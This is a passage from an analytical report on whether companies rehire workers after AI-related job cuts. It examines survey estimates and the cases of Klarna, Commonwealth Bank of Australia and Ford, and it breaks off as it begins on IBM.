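Hong reports the survey accurately, but the survey result is implausible. About 160 million Americans are employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 19.1% of that is about 30 million people. From January 2025 to October 2026, US employers cited AI in about 176,000 announced job cuts. SHL's result implies a number about 170 times larger. It should be smaller, because it includes only people whom an employer later asked back.

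If 176,000 Americans had lost jobs to AI, a random sample of 1,029 workers should include about one of them. SHL found about 197 who said they had lost a job to AI and been asked to return.

Challenger's count misses unannounced layoffs and those that employers don't publicly attribute to AI, but these omissions can't explain a gap this large. Thirty million is about 60 times the number of jobs that the finance chiefs' plans implied for all of 2026, and about 17 times the job cuts that US employers announced for any reason in the period. It is also far above estimates of how many jobs AI could readily take. SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals, found that 5.1% of wage and salary jobs were at least half automated and had no nontechnical barrier to displacement, such as clients who prefer to deal with a person.

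Sampling error doesn't explain it either. SmarterArticles cites a margin of five percentage points, and the low end of that range would still be about 14%, or more than 22 million people.

The respondents probably understood the question more broadly than Challenger's category. Someone might reasonably say that AI had replaced them for a while if their manager gave their weekly report to a chatbot, then gave it back because the chatbot got the numbers wrong. A freelancer who lost a client or an employee who was moved to another team might say the same. SmarterArticles describes the respondents as "laid off or replaced by AI", and if SHL's question had similar wording, a worker might say yes after a seasonal layoff unrelated to AI. The answers may also refer to any point in a career, while Challenger's 176,000 covers 22 months.

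Careless answers are another likely cause. In an online survey, some people click through without reading or choose the answer that seems more interesting. This distorts results most when the experience is rare. If the true figure is one in a thousand, 5% of respondents answering carelessly can produce fifty times as many false cases as real ones. Careless answering would have to be very common to produce 19.1% by itself, so much of that figure probably comes from respondents interpreting "replaced" loosely.

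SHL also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells tests of what employees can do, and its senior vice president, Lucy Beaumont, blames the reversals on employers' lack of an objective measure of what their employees can do. The survey may still be useful on what people think about being asked back, but it should carry almost no weight as an estimate of how often that happens.

### A likely range

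Between a third and two-thirds of employers that cut jobs because of AI appear to have refilled at least some of them, and the lower figure, from Robert Half, is safer to use. The share of jobs refilled is much less certain because only Careerminds measured it. Its range of 26% to 60% comes from a sample that probably over-represents employers that had reason to reverse their cuts. Forrester's forecast of half is possible on this evidence, but likely too high.

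None of the sources gives a rate at which people laid off because of AI return to their old employers. The best available substitute is Visier's rate of 5.3% for all layoffs. If all 176,000 announced AI cuts had ended in dismissals and employers had rehired at that rate, about 9,300 people would have returned. At three times that rate, about 28,000 would have. The Next Web's headline about lower pay applies, at most, to a group of roughly that size.

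## Klarna's return to human customer service agents

Klarna is a Swedish bank best known for "buy now, pay later" loans. In May 2025, the headline of The Independent's *Klarna’s AI replaced 700 workers* (2025) added that the company wanted "some of them back". But Klarna says that it never employed the agents, that the figure of 700 measured work rather than people, and that the hiring scheme behind the headline started with two agents.

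### What the 700 figure measured

On 27 February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that its customer service assistant, powered by OpenAI's technology, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month worldwide. Klarna said that this was two-thirds of its customer service chats and that the assistant had done as much work as 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

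Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's co-founder and chief executive, explained the 700 figure soon afterwards in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* (2024). He said Klarna had needed 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. The figure is therefore an estimate of how much less human labour Klarna had to buy.

He did not give the formula, and it can't have been just the number of conversations multiplied by the old handling time. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, a month's work for some 2,600 people. But human agents often handle several chats at once, and some of the assistant's conversations presumably ended with a person. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024 and found that it recited the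 documentation and quickly passed him on to human support.

Klarna's own figures imply that the assistant handled two-thirds of the chats but reduced the need for agents by less than a quarter. This is plausible if it mostly handled quick questions. Agents also answer phone calls, which the share of chats doesn't include.

The agents worked for large customer service companies that Klarna paid as suppliers. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for those suppliers in 2024 and what it now expected to pay them. It is unknown what happened to the agents. A supplier that lost some of Klarna's business could have dismissed agents, moved them to another client or stopped replacing those who left. Investors saw a threat to such companies. Shares in Teleperformance, a call centre provider, fell sharply after the announcement, according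 to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg interview.

Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the assistant's launch would lead to no layoffs in the short term, but some later accounts reported layoffs. CX Dive (2025), a trade publication, wrote that Klarna had "laid off workers" when it introduced the assistant. Klarna had dismissed about 800 of its own staff in 2022, after investors lost enthusiasm for companies like it, but Siemiatkowski said that none of them were customer service agents and that the cuts were unrelated to AI.

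The savings are also harder to credit to AI than the announcement suggests. Fintech Takes, a financial technology newsletter, used Klarna's filing for its US share listing to show that customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The larger drop, $47 million, came before the assistant existed. The $37 million drop in 2024 is close to Klarna's $40 million estimate but doesn't confirm it, because Klarna was estimating savings against a budget rather than the previous year's costs.

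### How Klarna's own staff shrank

Klarna's employees are a separate group from the service agents, and their number fell for a different reason. Klarna stopped recruiting in October 2023 and did not replace people who left. It had about 4,500 staff when the freeze began and 3,500 in 2024, according to *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025). In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Siemiatkowski hoped eventually to reach 2,000. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which covers the Swedish holding company that owns the bank, lists 3,422 employees at the end of 2024 and 2,795 a year later, plus 354 consultants.

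Ordinary turnover is enough to explain nearly all of this decline. Siemiatkowski put Klarna's natural attrition at 20% a year. At that rate, a company of 4,500 people that hired nobody would have 3,600 after one year and 2,880 after two, slightly more than Klarna had. In 2025, 740 employees left, or 22%. The annual report does not separate resignations from dismissals, so it can't show whether Klarna forced anyone out, but the decline could have happened without layoffs.

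The freeze was not quite total either. If 740 people left and the headcount fell by only about 630, Klarna must have taken on at least 110 people during the year. (The report gives two slightly different starting figures, and the other one implies nearly 170.)

AI let Klarna manage without hiring replacements, or at least led its managers to believe they could. In December 2024, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna would raise the remaining staff's salaries faster as AI made the company more efficient, Fortune (2024) reported.

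The annual report offers some support for that promise. Klarna's expense for share-based pay rose from 901 million kronor in 2024 to 1,499 million in 2025, while the average number of employees fell from 3,809 to 3,027. The expense per employee therefore roughly doubled. But Klarna listed its shares in New York in September 2025, and its highest-paid person received 467 times the median employee's pay, so the average may be a poor guide to what most employees received.

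Whatever the remaining employees gained, they were not the people answering customers' questions.

### The reversal in May 2025

In February 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that AI could already do every job that humans do. In May he told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organised its service, and that the result was "lower quality". The most quoted phrase from the May interview, that cost-cutting had "gone too far", was Bloomberg's summary rather than a direct quotation. Bloomberg's updated article, *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025), narrowed the claim to cost-cutting in customer service.

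Klarna had saved money during its lean years by using AI and by outsourcing more of its operations, and Siemiatkowski's remedy was aimed at the outsourcing. Klarna would recruit its own remote agents "in an Uber type of setup", with the eventual goal, according to The Star, of replacing "the few thousand human agents" its suppliers provided. He announced no plan to take chats away from the AI assistant. Most retellings interpret him as saying that the chatbot was bad, and he may have meant that in part.

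He had already told CBS News in early 2024 that people should still be able to reach a human, so his promise that customers always could was also not much of a change. His view that human service should be good enough to attract customers, rather than a cost to reduce, does seem new.

The new agents would work from home, anywhere in Sweden, and choose their own hours. Klarna had students, people in rural areas and some of its keener customers in mind for the work. Two agents were working when Siemiatkowski gave the interview. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, with the freelance service agents as the only exception, and was "very much still AI-first".

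### Contracts and pay

Klarna has published little about the terms for any of the people who handle its customer service.

| Group | How many | Who engages them | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced agents | About 3,000 before the assistant, a little over 2,000 after | Klarna's suppliers | Not public |
| Remote agents, from May 2025 | Two at the start, no later count | Klarna, as freelancers | From 400 kronor, probably an hour |
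| Direct hires, reported in November 2026 | A "small number" | Klarna | Not public |

The figure of 400 kronor ($41.17) comes from Ivanova, who does not say what period it covers. An hourly rate is the only reading that makes much sense, because 400 kronor for an eight-hour day would be about $5 an hour, and it would be hard to recruit workers at that wage in Sweden.

If the rate of 400 kronor is hourly, the new agents were probably not cheap. A freelancer would bill about $82,000 for a 2,000-hour year. The $40 million that Klarna expected to save, divided by 700 agents, is about $57,000 each, or $29 an hour over the same hours. Klarna paid that amount to suppliers, who had to cover offices, managers and a profit from it, so the suppliers' agents must have earned less.

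This comparison is rough. The $57,000 depends on Klarna's estimate of 700, and freelancers bear costs that an employer would normally cover, such as holidays and hours when no customers call. A freelancer whom Klarna needs for only ten hours a week also has a low income despite the good hourly rate. Still, the only published pay figure in the case suggests that the new workers earn a higher rate than the different people who did the work before.

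It is not clear what became of the scheme. Klarna's annual report lists no temporary employees and none on contracts without guaranteed hours at the end of 2025, so the remote agents were not on its payroll as flexible staff. They could be among the 354 consultants or work through a supplier, or Klarna could have dropped the pilot. The report, which Klarna's board signed in February 2026, describes outsourcing customer service as a strategic choice that makes Klarna more efficient and gives customers high-quality support. Nine months earlier, Siemiatkowski had talked of replacing the outsourced agents.

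### Developments since the reversal

Siemiatkowski qualified his Bloomberg remarks over the following weeks. He had clarified them by 20 May, according to *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* by Floyd March (2025). In June he told an audience in London that Klarna would use people for a VIP service. "Two things can be true at the same time," he said of the AI and the hiring, according to *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service* (Davis, 2025).

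By November 2025, Siemiatkowski estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved Klarna $60 million. That is 22% more work than in early 2024, but Klarna's active users had grown by 32% in the previous year alone, so the assistant may have been handling the same share of a larger number of inquiries. A Klarna spokesperson told CX Dive in May 2025 that it handled two-thirds of all inquiries, the same fraction that the company had given for chats in the assistant's first month.

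Klarna's second-quarter results for 2026 do not give headcount, pay per employee or the assistant's share of contacts (Klarna, 2026). An undated company profile below its full-year results lists 2,500 employees. Siemiatkowski had predicted that number for about May 2026, and the workforce would have reached it around the middle of the year if it had kept shrinking by a fifth annually. But the profile's figure is round and unsourced, so the 2,795 in the annual report is more reliable.

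Klarna's second-quarter results list $58 million in customer service and operations costs, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier. These costs grew faster than the number of active consumers (8%) but more slowly than revenue (27%). Klarna may be spending a little more on each customer's service, as Siemiatkowski said it should. But the category also covers other operations, and currency movements affect the total because Klarna earns and spends in many countries, so a rise of this size can't show that Klarna hired more agents.

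In November 2026, a Klarna spokesperson told Hong that the company needed human agents "for complex, sensitive cases". Klarna had previously left all such work to suppliers, but it had begun to hire a "small number" of highly skilled people directly, partly to learn where customers most valued human contact. It did not say how many people it had hired or what it paid them.

### A retreat from AI, or a small addition

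Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, thinks Klarna retreated. She told CX Dive that the company had "overpivoted" to cutting costs and was almost "the poster child for bad AI deployment". She said customers complained that the assistant gave generic answers and couldn't deal with complicated questions. Siemiatkowski's own comments about quality support her. They are more believable because chief executives seldom volunteer that their service has got worse, especially while trying to sell shares in the company, as Klarna was in May 2025.

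But Klarna had also reported, in its results for the first quarter of 2025, that customer satisfaction had not dropped after it introduced the assistant. This is compatible with Leggett's criticism if most questions are easy. If 90 customers in 100 ask when a payment is due and get an instant answer, the average score can stay steady even if the other ten are furious. Klarna says it now wants people to serve customers like those ten.

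Much stronger evidence supports the other interpretation, that Klarna added a few humans to a service in which AI kept its role. After the supposed retreat, Klarna raised its estimate of the assistant's work, its own workforce kept shrinking, and it quantified its hiring only as "two" and "small". It would have had to recruit hundreds of agents to undo what it announced in 2024.

The service was "mostly automated" only in the sense that about two-thirds of inquiries went to the assistant. People still did most of the work, because Klarna continued to pay for a few thousand outsourced agents while the assistant did the work of about 850. Klarna had never stopped using human agents, so it is misleading to say that it returned to them.

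News reports have nonetheless used Klarna as an example of rehiring. In *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, for the Associated Press, Bussewitz (2026) wrote that some companies "end up rehiring laid-off workers" and gave Klarna as an example a few paragraphs later. She said only that Klarna began recruiting human representatives again, but a reader would naturally assume that these were laid-off workers returning.

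Of the four ways a cut job can come back, Klarna's hiring is closest to employing somebody else locally, at first on freelance terms. Even that overstates the return of cut jobs, because Siemiatkowski meant the remote agents to replace outsourced agents who were still working, which would leave the assistant's share of the work unchanged. The direct hires of 2026 are better candidates for refilled roles, because they may have taken back some difficult cases that the assistant had handled badly. Gartner's forecast about customer service counts companies, so Klarna could qualify as a reversal because of those few hires alone.

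Klarna's case does not support the claim that employers rehire workers for less pay. Klarna has not reported rehiring any of the agents whose work the chatbot took over, and those agents had been paid by Klarna's suppliers rather than by Klarna. If Klarna had fully carried out the remote-agent plan, the outsourced agents who kept their jobs when the chatbot was introduced would have been most at risk of losing pay.

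## Commonwealth Bank of Australia's reversal of 45 job cuts

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest bank, cut the jobs of 45 of its customer service workers because of an AI "voice bot". About three weeks later, it admitted that it still needed the jobs and offered to let the workers stay. The case is a fairer test than Klarna's of whether employers take people back for less pay, because Klarna never employed the agents whose work its chatbot took over. However, most of the 45 CBA workers had probably not left yet.

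### The voice bot and the 2,000 calls

The bot went live on the bank's customer enquiries line in June 2025. It identified what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist where necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. It also checked callers' identity and gave them their balances, according to MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable*, an article for mortgage brokers. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. On 29 July, the bank confirmed that it was cutting 45 jobs as part of a shift to AI, Reuters (2025) reported.

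A reduction of 2,000 calls is small relative to 45 jobs. If each call took ten minutes, they would add up to about 333 hours, or nine people working a 38-hour week. To occupy 45 people, the calls would have to last 51 minutes each, much longer than a customer needs to check a bank balance.

The bot could still have saved enough work by shortening the calls that went on to a human. Saving 30 seconds on each of 165,000 calls a week would account for the other 36 jobs. The bank's call centre staff, estimated at 2,400 to 3,000 people, could easily answer that many calls. So the cut may have been reasonable in theory, provided that customers didn't start calling more often.

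### Evidence that calls were rising

The Finance Sector Union, which represents Australian bank workers, called the bank's claim of falling call volumes "an outright lie". Its members reported that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones, according to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*.

The bank's claim may have been true in the narrow sense that staff received fewer calls than they would have without the bot. If the bot diverted 2,000 calls a week while customers made 5,000 extra ones, staff would still have had 3,000 more to answer. Neither side appears to have published the weekly totals, but the union's evidence was good even without those figures, because a bank with too many call centre staff has no obvious reason to pay overtime or put team leaders on the phones.

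According to the union, managers eventually admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months. They apparently knew about the extra calls and expected them to stop. That is a mistake about demand, and the bot may have worked as intended. Or it may have annoyed customers into calling again, but the bank's admission doesn't establish this. The case is at least as much a lesson about cutting staff during a busy period as about automating customer service too soon, which is how ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* treats it.

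### From the tribunal to the apology

In early August, the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace relations tribunal. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the union complained the bank was not being open about call volumes. The bank dropped the cuts on Thursday 21 August, before the next hearing, due the following Monday, and before the Commission had to decide whether the bank needed the jobs.

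The bank may also have wanted to end awkward publicity. Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, had a seat at a government meeting on productivity that same week, and the union had been using the job cuts to question whether he should be there.

The bank told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles "were not redundant". The magazine's article *CBA reverses AI driven job cuts admits error* also reports that the bank apologised to the workers and began reviewing its internal processes. The admission has some legal weight because a redundancy in Australia is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job.

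The 45 workers could stay in their current roles, look for another job at the bank, or go ahead with leaving, according to the bank's statement in The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The union said those who left would receive an exit payment.

People can only "continue" in a role or "proceed" with leaving if they are still employed, which suggests that the bank cancelled the redundancies before they took effect. Those who stayed would then be retained employees rather than rehires and, unlike Dana at the Ohio utility, would have lost no wages. They still spent several weeks expecting to lose their jobs, in some cases after decades at the bank.

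The bank later kept another 11 roles that it had planned to cut, according to the Finance Sector Union's *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues*. Ten were in its mortgage broker and consumer finance teams, and one was a digital accessibility manager. The union did not link these cuts to AI.

### Who stayed, and on what pay

Neither the bank nor the union seems to have published how many of the 45 workers stayed. At least one, Kathryn Sullivan, did not. Sullivan, then 63, had worked at the bank for 25 years and had spent the last few writing scripts for its "Bumblebee" chatbot and testing the answers. Rose reports in *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI* that Sullivan told the bank's annual meeting in October 2025 that some of the jobs on offer were different from the ones the workers had lost. The chairman, Paul O'Malley, replied that the bank had made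 a mistake.

*Bank Worker Sacked After She Trained AI Chatbot That Tookover Her Job*, from the Nigerian news site Legit.ng, reports that Sullivan refused the offer because it was for a different role. The bank may no longer have had her old job to offer, because the work on the chatbot had finished. That would explain why it offered a different role, without any attempt to pay her less for the same work, but the pay for the new role isn't public.

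Bumblebee, the system Sullivan described training, handled written messages, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA’s AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, whereas the bank had attributed the 45 cuts to a bot that answered phone calls. Some later reports treat the two systems as one. The Australia Today's *Major Aussie bank cuts 300 jobs after $5bn profit* reports that all 45 workers trained their own replacement, but only Sullivan is known to have described doing so.

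Workers who kept their current roles very probably kept their pay, because they stayed under the same enterprise agreement, the collective contract that sets pay and conditions at the bank. The union also had good reason to publicise a pay cut. In several statements about the case, it complained about stress, secrecy and offshoring but did not mention lower pay for those who stayed. This evidence is indirect but fairly strong. It is weaker for anyone who moved to another job at the bank, since that job could have been on a different grade.

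The union said in September 2026 that the bank's offer in the current pay talks was either no guaranteed rise or a total of 2.5% over three years. If prices rise faster than that, all of these workers could still lose real pay, along with the bank's other staff under the agreement.

### The complaint about jobs in India

The voice bot dispute overlapped with a larger one about offshoring. In June 2025 the bank had announced 283 job cuts in technology and retail banking services while advertising jobs with the same titles at its Indian subsidiary. The Finance Sector Union argued that this broke the enterprise agreement. According to its *CBA sacking Australian workers while hiring for the same role in India*, one of the agreement's grounds for redundancy is that the bank no longer needs anyone to do the work.

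At the first Fair Work Commission meeting on this dispute, the bank agreed to explain in writing how the Indian jobs differed from the ones it was cutting. The union found the explanation inadequate and went back to the Commission in September. The Commission then directed the bank to carry out a review. The bank had at first denied replacing any Australian jobs directly, but the review found that two of the roles were going to India, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA held to account*. The bank also withdrew 30 of the Indian job advertisements.

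According to Broker News' *CBA under pressure over redundancies*, the bank replied that it had already explained in June why it no longer needed the two roles. It considered the matter resolved and said a memorandum from the Commission reflected this.

Two jobs out of 283 is less than 1%, far from wholesale replacement. But the bank reviewed its own decisions, and two is only the number it acknowledged. It may have withdrawn the 30 advertisements because the jobs really were the same, or because it did not think 30 vacancies justified another hearing. People with the same title can also do different work, particularly in technology.

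A company can also move work abroad without replacing individual jobs one for one. The union reported that the bank's Indian workforce grew from 5,630 to 6,788 in a year. If a bank lets its Australian teams shrink and gives new projects to its Indian ones, a review that compares jobs one by one will find very few replacements. O'Malley defended the Indian staff at the annual meeting, partly on the grounds that workers in another time zone can serve customers around the clock.

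The July 2025 cuts also involved offshoring. Only 45 of the 90 jobs cut in that round were lost to the voice bot, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*. The others included specialists who answered customers' written messages, and the bank's Indian subsidiary was advertising for more people to do that work. The union's announcements of the reversal do not mention these specialists. The bank may therefore have kept its phone staff on their old pay while moving some of the messaging work to a lower-wage country.

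### Job cuts in 2026

The bank has made much larger cuts since then. It cut about 300 jobs early in 2026, most of them in technology. In July it announced another 176 job cuts in technology and engineering. The union accused it of advertising similar jobs in India, which the bank denied. In September it planned to cut at least 172 technology jobs in New South Wales and redeploy another 232 people, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026).

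The union puts the total for 2026 at more than 1,000 job cuts. The three rounds add up to only about 650, so the union must be counting other cuts too, perhaps including roles whose holders were redeployed. The bank says more than 500 people whose roles it cut in 2026 have moved to other jobs there. If both figures are right, up to half of the cuts did not end anyone's employment. There is no public information on whether those people took lower pay when they moved.

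It is unclear how many of these cuts were due to AI. The bank attributed the September round to changes in customers' needs, technology and working methods, without naming AI. It is spending A$90 million on a training programme for an "AI-ready workforce". A parliamentary committee planned to question the heads of Australia's four biggest banks in November about AI and offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). By that article's count, the four banks had cut or planned to cut about 6,000 jobs since September 2025.

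The bank may have learned to explain its cuts more vaguely, since call centre workers can't check whether "technology" justifies a restructuring. In July 2025 it said it was getting fewer calls, and the people answering the phones could see that this was wrong.

### Why these workers were in a strong position

The bank's claim was false, but that would have helped the workers little without a union. A single call centre worker might notice more calls but wouldn't know whether other teams were also getting more. The union collected reports from many workers and had the staff and money to bring a dispute. The Commission then set a date by which the bank would have to defend its figures.

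The bank's quick reversal was probably the main thing that protected the workers' pay. After three weeks, they still had their contracts and knew the job, and the bank was short of people to answer its phones. It also had about 220 other frontline vacancies in retail banking. To save money on the 45 jobs, it would have had to complete the redundancies, pay the workers to leave, and recruit and train cheaper replacements, while the union disputed whether the jobs were redundant. Keeping the existing staff was easier and possibly cheaper.

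Dana's employer, by contrast, waited eight months. By then Dana might have run out of savings, and the utility could offer a new contract without having to change an existing one. A longer gap generally gives an employer more freedom over pay, unless the worker has found a better job.

The 45 workers made up about 0.1% of the bank's Australian staff, so their case is almost no evidence of how often employers reverse AI layoffs. Records of rehired employees, such as Visier's, would also exclude anyone who never left the payroll.

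The case is also unrepresentative in a way that could affect pay. It became public because a union fought the cuts, and the same union was there to defend the workers' terms. Forrester predicted that employers would quietly reverse cuts, which is more likely where nobody is in a position to object. The Commonwealth Bank case can't show whether employers in those workplaces are cutting returning workers' pay.

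## Ford's veteran engineers and IBM's human resources staff

Ford recruited experienced engineers, some of whom had worked there before. IBM automated some of its personnel work and recruited programmers and salespeople. Later accounts misreported the hiring as the return of sacked workers, and both companies appear on most lists of those that rehired people after AI failed. Neither has described anything like what happened at Commonwealth Bank, which admitted that cutting particular jobs was a mistake and then kept them.

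### What Ford said

In June 2026, Ford ranked first among mainstream car brands in an annual quality study by the market research firm J.D. Power, and its executives told reporters how they had done it. Bloomberg reported, in an article republished by SupplyChainBrain as *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, that Ford had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years. They train younger staff and reprogram AI tools that had not worked well enough. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had "mistakenly" thought it could get a high-quality product "by just introducing artificial intelligence" and giving it the design requirements.

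Poon also told The Verge that many experienced employees had left before Ford could pass their knowledge on to its AI systems, according to Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans* (2026). This could hurt because a written requirement might specify the load that a bracket must carry, but not that an earlier version cracked in cold weather. An engineer who remembers the cracks would ask for another test, while software trained only on the requirements would lack the information to suggest one. Managers in Robert Half's survey similarly cited institutional knowledge as a reason for reinstating roles.

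Most of the new arrivals don't seem to have taken over an old job. Ford (2026) describes them as internal auditors, free from daily production schedules, who run mandatory weekly reviews to find weak points in a design before it reaches the factory. Some headlines called them quality inspectors, which suggests that they check finished cars on the assembly line. If Ford had no such reviewers before, these are new jobs, even when a former employee holds one.

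### How many had worked at Ford before

Nobody has published how many of the 350 engineers had worked for Ford before. Bloomberg wrote that "many" were former employees and that others came from suppliers. Rogelberg (2026) also describes a mixture of the two in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*. Another Carscoops article also lists recruits from rival carmakers and promotions within Ford.

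Ford's own descriptions vary. It told Rogelberg that it had "hired" more than 350 specialists, but told the car site Motor1 that it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent". Rosenholtz quotes the Motor1 statement in full in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026) counts them all as rehires. Stan wrote for The Next Web, which published the headline about lower pay two months later.

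| Account | Number | How Ford got them |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's article on the J.D. Power result | Roughly 300 | Hired |
| Ford's statement, quoted by Rosenholtz | More than 350 | Internal promotions or new talent |
| Bloomberg's report, republished by SupplyChainBrain | 350 | Hired, many of them former employees and others from suppliers |
| Carscoops | Over 350 | Hired, promoted and brought back |
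| Stan | 350 | Rehired |

The two Ford totals would be consistent if the company hired about 300 people from outside and promoted about 50. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the smaller total appears with the word "hired" and the larger one with a mention of promotions.

"New talent" is an odd description of people who had already spent decades at Ford, but it could still include them. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said on the press call that Ford had "brought back technical specialists". That supports Bloomberg's account that former employees were among them, though he could also have meant that Ford had brought back a type of job rather than former employees.

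Even the number of former employees would not show how many had been laid off and rehired, since some may have retired or resigned. Suppose 120 of the 350 had worked at Ford before, and 60 of them had retired and 45 had resigned for other jobs. Only the other 15, about 4% of the 350, would have been rehired after a layoff, but all 120 would be boomerang employees, and it would still be fair to call them "many."

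### Whether AI had cost them their jobs

Ford laid off engineers shortly before and during the three years in question. In August 2022 it cut 3,000 white-collar jobs and 1,000 contract positions, mostly in the United States. In June 2023 it began cutting several hundred more salaried jobs, most of them in engineering, according to Michigan Public's *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost* (2023).

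At the time, Ford gave cost and electric cars as its reasons for the 2022 cuts. Fortune (2022) quotes an email to staff in which Ford's leaders called its cost structure "uncompetitive", and a spokesman said the cuts included engineers who worked on combustion engines. Jim Farley, the chief executive, had said much of the workforce lacked the right skills for battery-powered vehicles. None of these statements cites AI, so the cuts do not count as AI-attributed layoffs.

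The timing also doesn't fit the idea that Ford's best-known AI systems replaced the laid-off engineers. MENA TECH reports that Ford introduced one camera system for spotting assembly faults in January 2024 and a second that December, both after the layoffs. However, these systems check parts on the factory floor, and Poon was talking about AI in design. It is unclear when Ford began to rely on the design tools, so the dates alone can't show whether AI replaced the engineers.

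An engineer whom Ford dismissed in 2022 could well have returned as one of its 350 veteran "gray beards." Ford has since scaled back its electric vehicle plans, which would make knowledge of combustion engines more useful again, regardless of how well its software works. But even if all 350 had been dismissed in those two rounds of layoffs, about 90% of the salaried workers Ford let go would not have returned.

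When Poon said that experienced people had "left", he didn't specify whether they had retired, resigned or lost their jobs. He admitted the mistake of neglecting their knowledge and expecting too much of the software. A company can make that mistake without dismissing anyone, by letting people retire and assuming it won't need to replace them.

### How hiring became firing and rehiring

Many news reports left out this uncertainty. *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident database, lists eleven headlines about the case. Nine say that Ford rehired its engineers or brought them back. One, from Gadget Review, says that Ford "fired its best engineers" first. The entry's AI-written summary, which the OECD says does not represent its official views, states that Ford "replaced experienced engineers" with AI.

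Ordinary news sites also reported layoffs at Ford. The summary of *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026) says that Ford "fired many of its engineers in favor of using AI". FOX 2 Detroit's *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (2026) refers to "AI-related layoffs", but its only evidence is Poon's comments and Ford's account of its hiring, neither of which mentions a layoff.

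These additions are understandable. Ford used words like "brought back", and readers already knew of companies that had cut staff for AI and regretted it. Farley had predicted that AI would replace half of white-collar workers. A reporter who hears that a company trusted AI too much and then needed experienced people can easily assume that it had laid them off to make room for the AI.

Motor1 updated its story and headline after receiving Ford's statement about promotions and new talent. The story's summary, a few lines above that statement, still says that Ford "rehired 350 engineers because AI couldn't reach the desired quality checks".

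### Whether the engineers improved the cars

The J.D. Power study measures problems that owners report in the first three months. Ford says that it had 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles than a year earlier, the largest improvement of any mainstream brand. It had ranked tenth among them in 2025. Farley said that warranty and recall costs were falling too, which was worth "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" to the company. (Rosenholtz attributes this saving to the rehired engineers, but Farley was talking about the lower costs in general.)

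The engineers probably deserve some of the credit, but Ford made too many other changes at the same time to tell how much. It put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one manager in 2023. It also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas and began checking designs with suppliers earlier. The largest improvement was in infotainment (the screens and sound systems), which Ford attributes to better software. Engineers who check hardware such as brackets have little to do with that software. Cars also take years to develop, so some of the designs these engineers reviewed may not be on sale yet.

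Ford told Rogelberg that AI was also very important to the improvement when combined with deep technical expertise, and that more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants now check details such as hose and electrical connections. It also runs more than 100,000 AI-powered tests on vehicle software, according to Carscoops. Ford therefore kept expanding its AI while hiring people to make it work better.

Ford's quality problem is not over, and in June 2026 it was still the most recalled carmaker in America. Galhotra called recalls a lagging indicator because they mostly concern older vehicles. He expected them to fall but would not say when.

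### What Ford pays them

There seems to be no public information on what the engineers earn, what the former employees among them earned before, or whether they are permanent staff. Rosenholtz suggests that Ford brought people back "temporarily to train their own replacements". Ford describes weekly reviews and mentoring, which sound more like continuing work, but it may need fewer of these engineers once it has built their knowledge into its tools.

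The circumstances suggest decent pay. Ford wanted scarce knowledge to solve a problem that had cost it billions, and some of the engineers it wanted had jobs at suppliers or rival carmakers, which usually means offering more money to get them to move. A retired engineer might accept less in exchange for shorter hours.

Even a list of salaries would have to be read alongside inflation and any changes in job duties. An engineer who left in 2015 on $120,000 and came back in 2024 on $140,000 would have had a 17% raise before inflation. But US consumer prices rose by roughly a third between those years, so the new salary would buy about 12% less than the old one did. A former manager who returns as a reviewer with no staff to supervise may earn less because the job is smaller. Neither case would show that Ford had used a failed AI project to cut anyone's pay.

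### The 8,000 people IBM is supposed to have sacked

The IBM story is less accurate than the Ford one. The usual version, which spread online in 2025, is that IBM sacked 8,000 people, mostly in human resources, gave their work to AI, found that the AI couldn't do it, and hired as many people back.

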